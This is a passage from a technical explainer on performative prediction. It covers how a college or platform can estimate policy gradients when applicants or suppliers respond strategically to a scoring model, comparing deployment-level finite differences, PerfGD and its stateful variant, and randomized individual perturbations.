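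A similar result holds in Sahoo and Wager's model when there is one feature and everyone has the same costs. Above the smoothness bound, an applicant's aim rises by 1/(1 + u) per point of raw score. This rate is always positive, so applicants with higher raw scores always aim higher, and only luck can change the order.

Sahoo and Wager consider equal costs a very strong assumption. Liu and colleagues also relax it, by letting the same effort and skill produce a higher score in a better environment. Applicants then stay ranked by skill multiplied by environment. If half the applicants in the example have an environment that reduces their scores by 20 percent, and skills are distributed identically in both halves, the college admits 28.9 percent of the favoured half and 11.1 percent of the other.

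Their equilibrium describes where competition could end up, but it doesn't model change over time, so we can't use it to determine whether a college that publishes its cutoff every year will get there.

### A finite number of applicants

Real colleges have finitely many applicants, and each year's draw is different, so the threshold never stops moving completely. At best, it stays close to s(β). Sahoo and Wager assume that each year brings n new applicants, drawn independently from the same population. In their simulation of populations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the threshold fluctuates around the mean-field equilibrium, and it fluctuates less as the population grows.

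They also prove how long a college must wait. Let κ be the *contraction factor*, the largest fraction of a gap between two thresholds that can remain after one round. The threshold is probably within a given tolerance of the equilibrium once the number of rounds is at least

log(tolerance/(2 × initial gap)) / log κ

and the population is large enough. Half the tolerance allows for what remains of the initial gap, and the other half for accumulated sampling error. With κ at 0.5, an initial gap of 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the formula gives 5.3, so the college must wait six rounds. With κ at 0.9 it would need 36, which for annual admissions means more than a generation.

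The required population is

n ≥ log(4t/δ)/(2M²)

where t is the number of rounds and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the tolerance. M is roughly the smallest share of scores within tolerance × (1 − κ)/2 of the threshold on one side, here 0.0125 points. If scores near the threshold have a density of 0.28, M is about 0.0035. A 5 percent chance of missing then requires some 250,000 applicants. This is very cautious. The usual approximation for the error in a quantile suggests that about 4,200 would be enough once the initial gap has faded.

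Both calculations rely on independent draws. If one year's exam is unusually hard, everyone's score falls together, and a larger population does not average this out.

### Signs that the threshold is not settling

A college can look for alternation by regressing each year's threshold on the previous year's, using only years with the same weights. The slope will be near −1 if the threshold is alternating steadily between two values, and near zero if it is fluctuating at random around a fixed value. Rises tend to follow falls even when the fluctuations are independent, so that pattern alone is not evidence of alternation. The size of the swings is a better guide. With 10,000 applicants and the density above, sampling alone gives the threshold a standard error of about 0.014, which is too small to explain a swing of 1.3 points like the one in the table.

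Cycles can also occur without a shortage of places. Jagadeesan and colleagues study an institution that has no capacity constraint and chooses a new threshold each round to minimize classification errors. If some subjects never change their features and the rest respond without noise, retraining alternates between two thresholds. Adding noise to the responses ensures that a stable threshold exists, at least in the sense that no small adjustment appears to reduce errors on current data. One can tell the two kinds of cycle apart by the share of people treated, which stays the same when a capacity constraint drives the cycle but usually changes when retraining does.

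A threshold that rises for several years and then suddenly collapses suggests that responses are jumping, as does a spike in scores at last year's threshold with a gap beneath it. Another warning sign is a threshold that settles at different levels depending on where it started, which could easily happen without noise. If everyone could raise their score by up to 3.16 points, any threshold between the raw 80th percentile and 3.16 points above it would stay the same from year to year, because enough applicants would raise their scores to exactly that level. The college would then have more applicants tied at the threshold than places left, and would have to choose among them by lot.

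If the threshold is cycling, the college can still estimate V(β, s, r) at the pairs of thresholds that have occurred. It can also estimate the effect of a small change in the weights for applicants who saw a particular s, or the effect in the first year after a change. If it expects the cycle to continue, it can average the outcome over a full cycle and try to raise that average. It cannot estimate the equilibrium policy value from these data, because it has never observed applicants responding to the equilibrium threshold. Sahoo and Wager's proof that their estimator recovers the policy gradient also assumes a variance above the convergence bound.

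The college may be able to stop the cycle instead. In the example with a variance of 1.5, it could add a random number with a variance of 0.92 or more to each score. This would raise the total variance to at least 2.42, but the college would then admit some applicants with lower scores. Or it could publish a guide figure that moves only a fifth of the way towards each new cutoff. Near the equilibrium, the gap would then shrink by more than 90 percent a year, if applicants responded to the guide and not to the cutoff.

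## Comparing deployments of different models

If its threshold settles, a college can estimate the policy gradient by changing the weights for everyone and observing the result. It raises one weight by a small amount δ, keeps the new model until applicants' responses and the threshold have settled, and records the average outcome. It then sets the weight δ below its original value and does the same. The estimate is a *finite difference*:

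[V(β + δ) − V(β − δ)] / 2δ

V(β) is the equilibrium policy value. The college doesn't need a theory of why applicants respond or how easily they can change. Because the college applies each model to all applicants, the estimate also includes the effect of the moving threshold, which a trial on a few applicants would miss.

### How large a change to make

Suppose V is a smooth function of the weight. With V and its derivatives taken at β,

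V(β + δ) = V + δV′ + δ²V″/2 + δ³V‴/6 + …

V(β − δ) = V − δV′ + δ²V″/2 − δ³V‴/6 + …

Subtracting and dividing by 2δ leaves V′ + δ²V‴/6, plus smaller terms. The bias is of order δ², so halving δ cuts it to a quarter. The college could use one fewer deployment by comparing β + δ with its present model, but the V″ terms would no longer cancel, and the bias would be of order δ.

A smaller δ also makes the estimate noisier. Let τ be the standard deviation of outcomes among subjects, and n the number of subjects under each model. Each average has a variance of τ²/n, and the difference between two averages has twice that. Dividing by 2δ gives

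standard error = τ / (δ√(2n))

With τ at 1, 10,000 subjects per model and δ at 0.1, the standard error is about 0.07. The δ that minimizes the expected squared error, counting both bias and noise, is

δ = (3τ / (|V‴|√n))^(1/3)

This best δ shrinks slowly as n grows, and halving it takes 64 times as many subjects. The total error is then inversely proportional to the cube root of n, so halving the error takes eight times as many subjects, compared with four for an ordinary average. The college doesn't know V‴, so it has to guess δ or try several values. If a large and a small δ give estimates that differ by more than noise would cause, the larger δ is probably too large.

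### Shocks that a larger sample cannot remove

The college uses the two models at different times, and other things change in between. One year's exam may be unusually hard, or a recession may make more students drop out. A common shock like this hits all subjects at once. If it has a standard deviation of ω in each deployment, the formula becomes

standard error = √(τ²/n + ω²) / (δ√2)

With ω at only 0.05, the shock alone contributes 0.35, and the total standard error rises from 0.07 to 0.36. If the true derivative were 0.2, the estimate would have the wrong sign about 29 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent without the shock. Cutting the sample to 400 subjects per model would increase the standard error as much, but adding subjects would not reduce the shock's contribution.

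The table uses the same numbers and an assumed V‴ of 6, which makes the bias equal to δ². The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

| δ | Bias | Standard error from sampling | Standard error from the shock | Typical error without the shock | Typical error with the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.141 | 0.707 | 0.141 | 0.721 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.354 | 0.071 | 0.361 |
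| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.177 | 0.053 | 0.185 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.024 | 0.118 | 0.093 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.014 | 0.071 | 0.250 | 0.260 |

The best δ is about 0.17 without the shock and 0.29 with it, and even at these values the error is three times as large with the shock. If V curves downward, a larger δ also lowers the average outcome during the comparison, because the two trial models together produce an average outcome about δ²|V″|/2 below that of the present model.

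Repeating the comparison reduces the shock's contribution slowly. Reducing it to 0.07 would take 25 pairs of deployments, or 50 years of annual admissions even if applicants adjusted at once. If shocks persist from one period to the next, they partly cancel between consecutive deployments. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the contribution from 0.35 to 0.16, but the correlation weakens the longer the college waits for responses to settle. The college can remove a steady trend more easily, by deploying the higher weight, then the lower weight twice, then the higher weight again. It can also avoid most of the problem by varying the weights across individuals within one period, as the next section explains.

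### When there are many weights

A model with d weights has d partial derivatives, and estimating each one takes a separate pair of deployments. With the nine features in Sahoo and Wager's simulation, the college would need 18 deployments to estimate a single gradient, or 16 if it kept the length of β fixed. It would need a new set of deployments after each adjustment of the weights.

*Derivative-free methods*, also called zeroth-order methods, offer an alternative. They change all the weights at once, in a random direction u of length one, and use the estimate

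(d / 2δ) × [V(β + δu) − V(β − δu)] × u

The factor d is needed because a random direction captures, on average, only 1/d of the gradient. Another version needs only one deployment and uses the estimate (d/δ) × V(β + δu) × u. This is right on average, apart from a small bias, but it can be extremely noisy. In the earlier example with a single test, V was 1.8 whatever the weight, so the policy gradient was zero. With δ at 0.1, the one-deployment estimate would be either 18 or −18.

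Subtracting a constant from V doesn't change the average of this estimate, because u is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one. Hikima and Takeda (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, showed that the noise is smallest when the constant is close to the current value of V. They estimate this value from earlier deployments by recalculating the outcomes under the current model, and give more weight to deployments that were close to the current one or had many samples. In the example, subtracting 1.8 would make both estimates correct.

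Even without noise, a single random direction gives a poor estimate of the gradient. With nine weights, the typical error of the two-deployment estimate is √8, or about 2.8, times the length of the gradient. Averaging over N directions divides this error by √N.

In *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, Hikima and Takeda (2025) compared random directions with changing one weight at a time in the same setting. They bounded the number of samples a search needs to reach a point where the gradient's length is at most g. If V is smooth enough, the bound grows as d^2.5/g⁵ when changing one weight at a time, and as d²/g⁵ when each step averages over many random directions. The bound in their earlier paper was d^4.5/g⁶. With nine weights, d^2.5 is three times d², but the bounds leave out constants that could matter more.

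Random directions do better because their bias is smaller. When the college changes the weights one at a time, each of the d partial derivatives has a bias of order δ². A random change of the same length spreads over all the weights, so each one moves by only about δ/√d, which makes the bias smaller. The search can then use a larger δ, which reduces the noise. This ranking depends on the kind of error. Hikima and Takeda note that Berahas and colleagues found changing one weight at a time more accurate than using random directions, assuming bounded errors that need not average to zero.

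These bounds are on the number of samples, but a college cares more about the number of deployments. Each random direction requires another pair of deployments, which is impractical for a college that admits students once a year, though easy for a website that can change its prices every hour. If the college has many applicants and common shocks are small, nine accurate pairs of deployments are better than hundreds of rough ones. If common shocks are large, each deployment gives only one noisy observation of V, however many applicants there are. The college then needs many deployments anyway, so it may as well use a new direction for each pair.

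### Comparing distributions instead of outcomes

Derivative-free methods use only the average outcome of each deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues compare the task to a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and learns only from the payouts. But an institution observes the features and outcomes of everyone it scores, so it can measure how their whole distribution changed.

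To use this information, suppose the data follow a distribution of known form, p(z; μ), whose parameters μ depend on β in an unknown way. For example, z might be normally distributed with a fixed variance and a mean that shifts with the model. The goal is now to minimize an average loss, which could be minus the outcome. The derivative splits, as before, into the loss gradient on current data and the effect of the shifting distribution. The second part is

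effect of the shift = J′ × E[loss × ∂ log p/∂μ]

where J is the matrix of derivatives of μ with respect to β, and J′ is its transpose. The expectation comes from the *log-derivative formula*. A change in μ changes the average loss by the integral of loss × ∂p/∂μ. Since ∂p/∂μ equals p × ∂ log p/∂μ, this integral is an average over the current data.

For normal data, the expectation is the covariance between the loss and z, divided by the variance of z. This is the slope from a regression of the loss on z, and one deployment is enough to estimate it. In the earlier example, the loss was βz and the average of z was β + 0.5. At β = −0.5, the slope is −0.5. The average of z rises one for one with β, so the effect of the shift is also −0.5, as in the earlier table.

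Only J requires a comparison between deployments, so dividing by δ magnifies only the noise in J. For normal data with one feature, the standard error of the shift is approximately that of the direct comparison multiplied by the correlation between the loss and z. With a correlation of 0.3, it would fall from 0.07 to about 0.02. If the loss is a linear function of z, the correlation is 1 and the standard error does not fall. Some common shocks also leave J unchanged. A recession that makes students leave early changes average outcomes but not reported test scores, so it would not affect J if μ described only those scores. An unusually hard exam would still affect J because it changes the scores themselves.

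In exchange, the institution has to know the form of the distribution, and getting it wrong causes a bias that more data will not remove. It also has to include in μ everything that responds to the model. For a college, μ has to include the relation between outcomes and reports as well as the reports themselves, because applicants with tutors may raise their scores more than others. The college would also have to compare the threshold across deployments.

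### Learning from past deployments

Izzo and colleagues estimate J from models that the institution has already used. Their algorithm, performative gradient descent or PerfGD, works as follows:

1. Make the first H deployments by small-step retraining. Record the weights and the estimate of μ each time.
2. Deploy the current model. Estimate μ from the new data, and average the gradient of the loss over them.
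3. Subtract the current weights from each of the last H sets of weights, and put the results side by side as a matrix Δβ. Do the same with the estimates of μ to get Δμ.
4. Estimate J as Δμ(Δβ)⁺, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. This is the least-squares fit of changes in μ to changes in the weights, and H should be at least the number of weights.
5. Use J and the log-derivative formula to calculate the effect of the shift, add the loss gradient from step 2, and move the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Then return to step 2.

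PerfGD needs only one deployment per step, and each deploys a model the institution was going to use anyway. In the simulation with five goods, it began by raising prices, as retraining does, then lowered them towards the best prices once it had enough history to estimate how demand responded.

The weakness is that the search itself determines which models are available for comparison. Take a single weight and two successive models that differ by Δ. If each estimate of μ is off by at most e, and the second derivative of μ is at most B in size, the error in J is at most

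2e/Δ + BΔ/2

With e = 0.01 and B = 1, the error bound is lowest at Δ = 0.2, where it is also 0.2. The search takes smaller steps as it approaches an optimum, and at Δ = 0.01 the bound is 2, ten times as large. The estimate therefore gets worse near the optimum, where it needs to be precise.

For this reason, the main guarantee of PerfGD assumes that the estimated gradient never falls below a fixed size, which amounts to stopping the search before it gets too close to a point where the gradient is zero. It also assumes one weight, one normally distributed feature with fixed variance, a bounded loss, and an average loss that is convex in β. Under these conditions, PerfGD reaches a point where the gradient is small. With several weights, past models may also all lie along a line, in which case the institution can't tell which weight caused a change in the data.

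### Planning the comparisons

Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, replaced this history with planned comparisons. At each step, the institution deploys its current model and then 2d variants, each with one weight raised or lowered by δ. It collects b samples under each model and uses them to estimate μ. For each weight, the difference between the two variants' estimates, divided by 2δ, gives one column of J. The institution then calculates both parts of the gradient from the fitted distribution and uses the gradient to update the model.

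One of their test problems shows what this adds. The model has two weights, each between −1 and 1, and the loss is z + β₂²/2. The average of z is β₁ + 0.5β₂ + β₁², so the average loss is zero when both weights are zero and reaches its minimum of −0.375 when both are −0.5. When both weights are zero, the loss gradient on current data is also zero, so retraining from there never changes them. PerfGD also stays there, because its first steps are retraining steps and produce no differences for it to learn from.

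Planned comparisons solve this problem. With δ at 1, raising β₁ gives an average z of 2 and lowering it gives 0, so half the difference is 1, the correct derivative. The same calculation for β₂ gives 0.5, which is also correct. The estimates are unbiased because the function is quadratic, so its third derivative is zero. However, the comparison raises the loss from zero for the starting model to an average of 1 for the two models that vary β₁.

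The bias and noise in J behave like those of the direct comparison. Hamaguchi and colleagues set δ to b^(−1/6), the same power of the sample size as in the formula above, which gives 0.5 for 64 samples and 0.22 for 10,000. Their proof covers many more cases than PerfGD's, including several weights and non-normal data. However, it requires a loss that is twice differentiable in β, which rules out a sharp admission threshold. A lottery in which the chance of admission rises smoothly with the score could meet this requirement.

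Hamaguchi and colleagues also compared how many samples each method needs for normal data with fixed variance and a polynomial loss. As before, the search stops when the gradient's length is at most g.

| Method | Growth in samples | Deployments per step |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative-free, one weight at a time | d^2.5/g⁵ | 2d |
| Derivative-free, random directions | d²/g⁵ | 2 per direction |
| PerfGD | d^1.5/g⁴, but it may fail | 1 |
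| Planned comparisons, one weight at a time | d^2.5/g⁵ | 2d + 1 |
| Planned comparisons, random directions | d²/g⁵ | 2 per direction, plus 1 |

The number of samples grows at the same rates for planned comparisons as for derivative-free search. Knowing the form of the distribution can reduce the noise, sometimes by a lot, but it does not change these rates in the worst case. Random directions again have the lower rate but need more deployments. With ten weights and b at 100, the version in the proof needs 2,001 deployments per step, compared with 21 for changing one weight at a time.

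Even 21 deployments per step would be too many for most institutions, so Hamaguchi and colleagues also tested a cyclic version. It estimates all of J once and then updates one column every K steps. With ten weights and K at 10, ten steps take 12 deployments instead of 210. Updating every column takes 100 steps, so this works only if J changes slowly. Hamaguchi and colleagues have no proof that this version converges.

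They tested the methods on four invented problems, with ten trials each and the same number of samples for every method:

- In the two-weight problem above, retraining and PerfGD stayed near the starting loss. Both versions of planned comparisons came close to the optimum, as did derivative-free search, which ended with a lower loss than the cyclic version (p = 0.027).
- In a pricing problem with ten goods, demand for each good started between 12 and 13 and fell by 2 for each unit of price. All prices began at the maximum of 5. For a good with a starting demand of 12.5, this earns 12.5, while the best price of about 3.1 earns 19.5. Both versions of planned comparisons quickly approached the best prices. The cyclic version did not differ significantly from derivative-free search (p = 0.375).
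- In a spam filter with ten weights, spammers changed their messages in response to the filter. Both versions again came close to the optimum.
- In a problem with five weights, the average of the data was a linear function of the weights. The fastest method here first fitted a linear model of the response and then optimized against it. The cyclic version came second.

The cyclic version beat PerfGD and both forms of retraining on all four problems. In several of these comparisons it won all ten trials, which gives a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible for this test with ten trials.

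These results are good evidence that planned comparisons can succeed where historical data are inadequate. They are weaker evidence of how the methods would perform in practice. The planned comparisons used the correct form of the distribution in every problem, whereas the linear model always assumed normal data, even in the pricing problem, where demand was Poisson. There were no common shocks, and everyone responded at once. The changes were also large. For the main method, tuning selected a δ of 1 in three of the four problems, which in the pricing problem means moving a price by a fifth of its permitted range. Hamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are sensitive to noise when the distribution shifts only a little.

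### When people adapt slowly

All of these methods assume that people have finished adapting to the current model. A comparison that ends too soon underestimates the response.

Suppose people close a fifth of the gap to their long-run behaviour each period. The institution starts from a settled state under β, deploys β + δ for one period, and then deploys β − δ for one period. In the first period, the data move a fifth of the way towards their long-run level under β + δ. In the second, they move a fifth of the way from there towards their long-run level under β − δ. The difference between the two periods is only 12 percent of the long-run difference between the two deployments.

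This can reverse the sign of the estimate. In the example with loss βz, the full derivative at β = −0.4 was −0.3, the sum of 0.1 from current data and −0.4 from the shift. The table gives the estimate for a very small δ.

| Periods under each model | Share of the response captured | Estimated derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 56% | −0.12 |
| 10 | 84% | −0.24 |
| 20 | 98% | −0.29 |

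If the institution ran each model for one period, it would lower β when it should raise it. To get close to the right answer, it would have to run two unwanted models for 20 periods each.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, proposed a way to avoid the wait. Their method, Stateful PerfGD, treats the current parameters of the data as a function of the current model and the previous parameters:

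μ(t) = m(β(t), μ(t−1))

It estimates two matrices of derivatives from past deployments, m₁ for the immediate effect of the weights and m₂ for the effect of the previous state. It fits them by least squares, as in PerfGD, but the explanatory variables include changes in the previous μ as well as changes in the weights. If μ and the weights each have d parameters, the fit needs at least 2d past differences.

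The long-run response follows from these two matrices. After one period, a change in the weights has an effect of m₁. In the next period, the weights contribute m₁ again and the earlier change contributes m₂m₁. Continuing in this way gives

J = (I + m₂ + m₂² + …) m₁ = (I − m₂)⁻¹ m₁

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, m₁ is 0.2 and m₂ is 0.8, so J is 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1, the correct long-run value. The rest of the method is the same as PerfGD, with the current data standing in for the long-run data. If the weights change slowly enough, the two stay close. The method also adds small random changes to the weights so that the history contains enough variation, although Izzo, Ying and Zou found that one can often leave these out.

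The guarantee requires the influence of the past to fade over time, and every aspect of the past to have some influence, since otherwise the institution could not estimate m₂. The squared length of the gradient then falls roughly as T^(−1/5), where T is the number of deployments, so halving it takes about 32 times as many deployments. This continues until errors in estimating μ prevent further progress.

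The simulations went much better than this. In one, each method had 50 deployments. Stateful PerfGD came close to the optimum even in the slowest case, where the data took 64 periods to lose 99 percent of the influence of their previous state. The other methods did worse the more slowly the data adapted. In a simulated spam filter, the spammers' objective penalized both departing from their original message and changing their current one, so they adapted gradually. Stateful PerfGD found the best filter in six deployments. Ordinary PerfGD and derivative-free search found it later, and retraining settled on a filter with a loss about 10 percent higher.

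The method can need fewer past deployments if people react only to a summary of the model. Izzo, Ying and Zou argue that most people respond to something like a credit score rather than to each parameter. The institution could then estimate the response to that one number and calculate how the number depends on the weights. In their simulation of such a case, this version converged faster. It would suit borrowers who see only their score, but not applicants who know the weights and can therefore choose which feature to improve.

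The long-run formula is most sensitive to estimation errors when people adapt slowly. In the example, estimating m₂ as 0.9 instead of 0.8 would double J from 1 to 2. The formula also multiplies any error in m₁ by five, and would multiply it by about 14 in the slowest of the simulations above. A common shock that fades over several periods makes estimation harder, because the data then drift much as they would if people were still adapting to the model.

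## Randomizing small changes across individuals

Comparing deployments is noisy mainly because they happen at different times. An institution can instead give people slightly different models during the same period. It chooses people at random, adds a small amount to a weight for some and subtracts the same amount for others, tells each person their adjusted weight, and uses it to score them. It then regresses outcomes on the changes. Everyone faces the same conditions, such as a recession or a particular exam, and because the changes average zero, the population as a whole behaves almost as it did before.

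### Paying suppliers slightly different amounts

Wager and Xu developed this design for a platform that pays freelancers, such as a ride-hailing company choosing what to pay drivers per trip. Demand varies daily with the weather and local events, which drivers can anticipate but the platform cannot. Drivers decide whether to work by comparing their other options with their expected revenue, which is the payment per trip times the rate at which the platform finds them trips.

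Changing everyone's payment from one day to the next would leave the comparison open to common shocks such as the weather. Instead, the platform offers driver i

pᵢ = p + bζᵢ

where p is the current payment, b is a small amount, and ζᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It then regresses participation, coded 1 for drivers who work and 0 for the rest, on bζᵢ. The slope is the *marginal response*, the change in a driver's chance of working per unit of pay when nobody else's pay changes.

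A general pay rise has a smaller effect. It attracts more drivers, each of them gets fewer trips, and some of the attraction disappears. Suppose that raising one driver's pay by 1 percent raises that driver's chance of working by η percent, and that 1 percent more drivers lowers everyone's match rate by λ percent. If a 1 percent rise for everybody increases the number of drivers by e percent, expected revenue per driver rises by only 1 − λe percent. Therefore

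e = η(1 − λe), which gives e = η/(1 + λη)

If η = 1 and λ = 0.5, then e = 0.67, and the regression alone would overstate the effect by 50%. The correction is negligible when drivers barely react to pay, or when demand exceeds supply by so much that extra drivers take no work from the others.

The regression supplies η. The platform has to know λ from its own matching system, which Wager and Xu consider more realistic than knowing what drivers want. The correction also depends on drivers caring only about expected revenue, so that a fall in trips discourages them exactly as much as an equivalent cut in pay. Without such a link, the marginal response can't be converted into the full effect. Wager and Xu give vaccination as an example where the link is missing. Randomizing who gets a vaccine measures how much it protects the recipient, but someone who doesn't respond to the vaccine still benefits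 when fewer neighbours are infected, and the size of that benefit can't be calculated from the direct effect.

### What the platform gains

In Wager and Xu's simulation, the platform earns 100 per unit of work and starts by paying 30. Each day it offers each supplier, at random, either 0.5 more or 0.5 less than the current payment, estimates the gradient of its profit, and adjusts the payment. The payment quickly converges to about 17, close to the best fixed payment. For comparison, a second platform offers everyone the same payment each day, drawn at random between 10 and 30, then fits a curve to the daily profits and picks the payment at its peak. It also ends with a reasonable payment, but it spends many days offering bad ones.

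The comparison was repeated 1,000 times, each over 200 days and with a random starting payment. With individual changes, average profit fell short of that from the best fixed payment by 0.025 during learning and 0.0045 afterwards. With common payments, the smallest average shortfalls were 0.57 and 0.12, and no single trial length achieved both. Adding a form of surge pricing raised the best attainable profit by 0.06, so learning from common payments lost far more profit than surge pricing would have added. The individual method had an advantage, however, because it used an exact description of how the simulated platform matched supply with demand.

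Their theory gives the same ranking. *Regret* is the total profit lost over T periods compared with using the best fixed payment throughout. In a very large market, the regret of the individual method grows no faster than log T if profit curves downward by at least some minimum amount at every permitted payment, whatever the day's demand. Ohad Shamir proved that the regret of a method that uses only one noisy total per period cannot grow more slowly than √T, even if profit is known to be quadratic. Between 100 and 10,000 periods, log T doubles while √T grows tenfold.

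The difference comes from the common shock. Earlier work had shown that searching is much faster when two options can be evaluated under the same shock, but a platform would need two identical cities to do that. Randomizing small changes across individuals achieves something similar within one city.

These small changes also cost little. The number of drivers working hardly changes, but drivers offered the higher payment are more likely to work, so the average payment per trip rises slightly. Wager and Xu prove that the added cost is at most a constant times b², so halving b cuts the bound to a quarter.

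### The same design for a scoring model

Sahoo and Wager adapt the design to a college with several weights. For each applicant, the college draws a vector ζᵢ of independent random signs, one for each weight, and sets

βᵢ = β + bζᵢ

The procedure is as follows:

1. Use the weights β until the threshold settles.
2. Draw the signs and tell each applicant their own weights, βᵢ, early enough for them to respond.
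3. Score each applicant's report Xᵢ as βᵢ′Xᵢ, and admit everyone above the one threshold r that fills the places.
4. Record the outcome Yᵢ for all applicants, including those the college turned away.
5. Regress the outcomes on the changes bζᵢ.

The coefficients estimate the model gradient:

estimate = (1/b) × (Σ ζᵢζᵢ′)⁻¹ × Σ ζᵢYᵢ

The college also varies the threshold each applicant faces, which lets it estimate the equilibrium gradient. The next section describes this step.

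With a single weight and equal numbers of plus and minus signs, the formula reduces to subtracting the average outcome of applicants with the lower weight from that of applicants with the higher weight, then dividing the difference by 2b. The earlier example with one test shows how this works. Raw scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each applicant reports a score that exceeds their raw score by a quarter of their weight, and the college admits one in five. Each admitted student stays ten months per point of raw score.

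| b | Admitted with higher weight | Admitted with lower weight | Threshold | Average months per applicant | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.050 | 1.800 | – |
| 0.01 | 21.3% | 18.7% | 1.050 | 1.799 | 10.4 |
| 0.05 | 26.5% | 13.5% | 1.047 | 1.779 | 10.4 |
| 0.10 | 33.0% | 7.0% | 1.040 | 1.716 | 10.4 |

The estimate is 10.4, the same as the model gradient calculated earlier. The policy gradient in this example is zero, as a pair of deployments would have shown. As with the feedback among drivers, the regression misses this because applicants with the higher weight gain places at the expense of applicants with the lower one, which can't happen when everyone's weight rises.

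### Why the coefficient tends to the model gradient

The college assigns signs at random, so applicants with a given ζ are on average like all the others. Their average outcome is therefore V(β + bζ, s, r). With V and its derivatives taken at β, and subscripts for derivatives with respect to individual weights,

V(β + bζ) = V + b Σₖ ζₖVₖ + (b²/2) Σₖ Σₗ ζₖζₗVₖₗ + …

In a large population, the coefficient on weight j is the average of ζⱼ times this expression, divided by b. Each square ζⱼ² is 1, and the product of two different signs averages zero. The constant V drops out, and of the terms in b only Vⱼ survives. The terms in b² are left with an odd number of signs, so they average zero as well. Working out the next terms in the same way gives

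coefficient = Vⱼ + b² × (Vⱼⱼⱼ/6 + ½ Σ Vⱼₖₖ) + …

where the sum runs over all the weights except j. As b shrinks, only the model gradient Vⱼ remains.

All of this takes place at the threshold during the experiment, so that threshold has to stay close to s(β). The distribution of scores is an average over all the combinations of signs. For every applicant whose weight on the test is b higher, there is on average another whose weight is b lower, so the effects proportional to b cancel and the threshold moves only by order b². In the table, the threshold falls by 0.0105 when b is 0.1, whereas raising the weight by 0.1 for everyone would have increased it by 0.1325.

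In their proof, Sahoo and Wager replace each applicant who faces changed weights with a fictional one who faces β, and whose raw features and costs differ just enough to produce the same score. The experiment then has the same distribution of scores as a population of slightly different people who all face β, so Sahoo and Wager's earlier results on equilibrium apply to it. As b shrinks, the fictional population approaches the real one, and its equilibrium threshold approaches s(β).

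If b is fixed, the coefficient converges to a finite difference like the one in the previous section, averaged over the signs of the other weights. If b instead shrinks slowly enough as the population grows, the coefficient converges to the model gradient. Besides the conditions that make the threshold settle, the proof assumes that an applicant's expected outcome depends only on their raw features, their costs and whether they get in. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where studying for the test makes someone a better student, although the regression would still capture that improvement because it compares the outcomes themselves.

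### Which common shocks cancel

With n subjects in total and outcomes that have a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of each coefficient is approximately

standard error = τ / (b√n)

With 20,000 subjects, b at 0.1 and τ at 1, this is 0.07, the same as for a pair of deployments with 10,000 subjects each and no common shock. A common shock with a standard deviation of only 0.05 raised that pair's error to 0.36. Here, a shock that adds the same amount to everyone's outcome has no effect, because it raises both averages equally.

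For the shock to cancel exactly, the regression needs an intercept. Wager and Xu's version subtracts the averages first, which is equivalent, but Sahoo and Wager's formula does neither. By chance, slightly more than half of the signs may be positive, and without an intercept, that imbalance causes part of the average outcome to be counted in the estimated effect. This error disappears in large populations but can be substantial at practical sizes. If the average outcome is 5 and τ is 1, leaving out the intercept raises the standard error from 0.07 to 0.36.

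Shocks that alter the effect of the weights do not cancel. Suppose a recession makes every admitted student in the example leave a month early. Rejected applicants have an outcome of zero with or without the recession, so the shock does not change everyone's outcome by the same amount. The college admits more people under the heavier weight, and each now stays a month less, so the coefficient falls from 10.4 to 9.1. That is the correct model gradient for a recession year, but the college may want the gradient for a typical year, which it can't estimate by adding more applicants from the same year. Wager and Xu make the same point about shocks to demand, which they can average out only by collecting data on many days. The error is still much smaller than in a comparison of deployments, which would count the whole fall in outcomes as an effect of the weights.

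An unusually hard exam can change the estimate too. If it lowers every test result in the example by 0.1, applicants with the higher weight lose more points than those with the lower weight, and the coefficient falls from 10.4 to 9.6. The equilibrium gradient changes by the opposite amount, so the policy gradient stays at zero. An exam that compresses the scores puts more applicants near the threshold, so a given change in the weights affects more of them. A shock that affects only one region adds noise but no bias, since the signs are independent of where people live. A shock related to the signs would cause bias, for instance if the college sent out the letters with higher weights a month late.

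The formula for the standard error also treats applicants as independent, although they share a threshold that depends on who else applied. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* shows that in ordinary randomized trials in markets, random variation in the shared price adds a term to the error of the direct effect, so conventional confidence intervals can be too narrow or too wide. These intervals remain accurate if the treatment doesn't change how strongly outcomes respond to the price. By analogy, the figure of 0.07 should be reliable if the model gradient is about the same at nearby thresholds. Sahoo and Wager prove that their estimate converges but give no standard error for it.

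### How large to make the changes

The standard error is inversely proportional to b, and the bias grows with b². The table assumes that τ is 1 and that every third derivative in the bias formula is 6, the value used for deployments.

| b | Standard error, 20,000 subjects | Standard error, 1,000,000 subjects | Bias, one weight | Bias, nine weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.707 | 0.100 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
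| 0.025 | 0.283 | 0.040 | 0.0006 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 0.141 | 0.020 | 0.0025 | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 1.000 |

For one weight and 20,000 subjects, the best b is 0.17, the same as for deployments without a common shock. An additive shock no longer raises it to 0.29. With nine weights, the best b falls to about 0.06, because changing the other eight weights at the same time adds to the bias. The added bias is largest when all the third derivatives have the same sign, as assumed here. If their signs differ, they partly cancel.

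The theory is little help in choosing b. Wager and Xu let b shrink in proportion to n^(−α), for any α between 0 and one half. At one half, the noise would no longer diminish as the market grew. Minimizing the sum of squared bias and variance in the formulas above gives α = 1/6. Sahoo and Wager prove only that a suitable sequence of values for b exists. Their simulations have a million applicants and set b to 0.025 for the weights. Few colleges have that many applicants, and with 20,000 the same b would make the standard error seven times as large.
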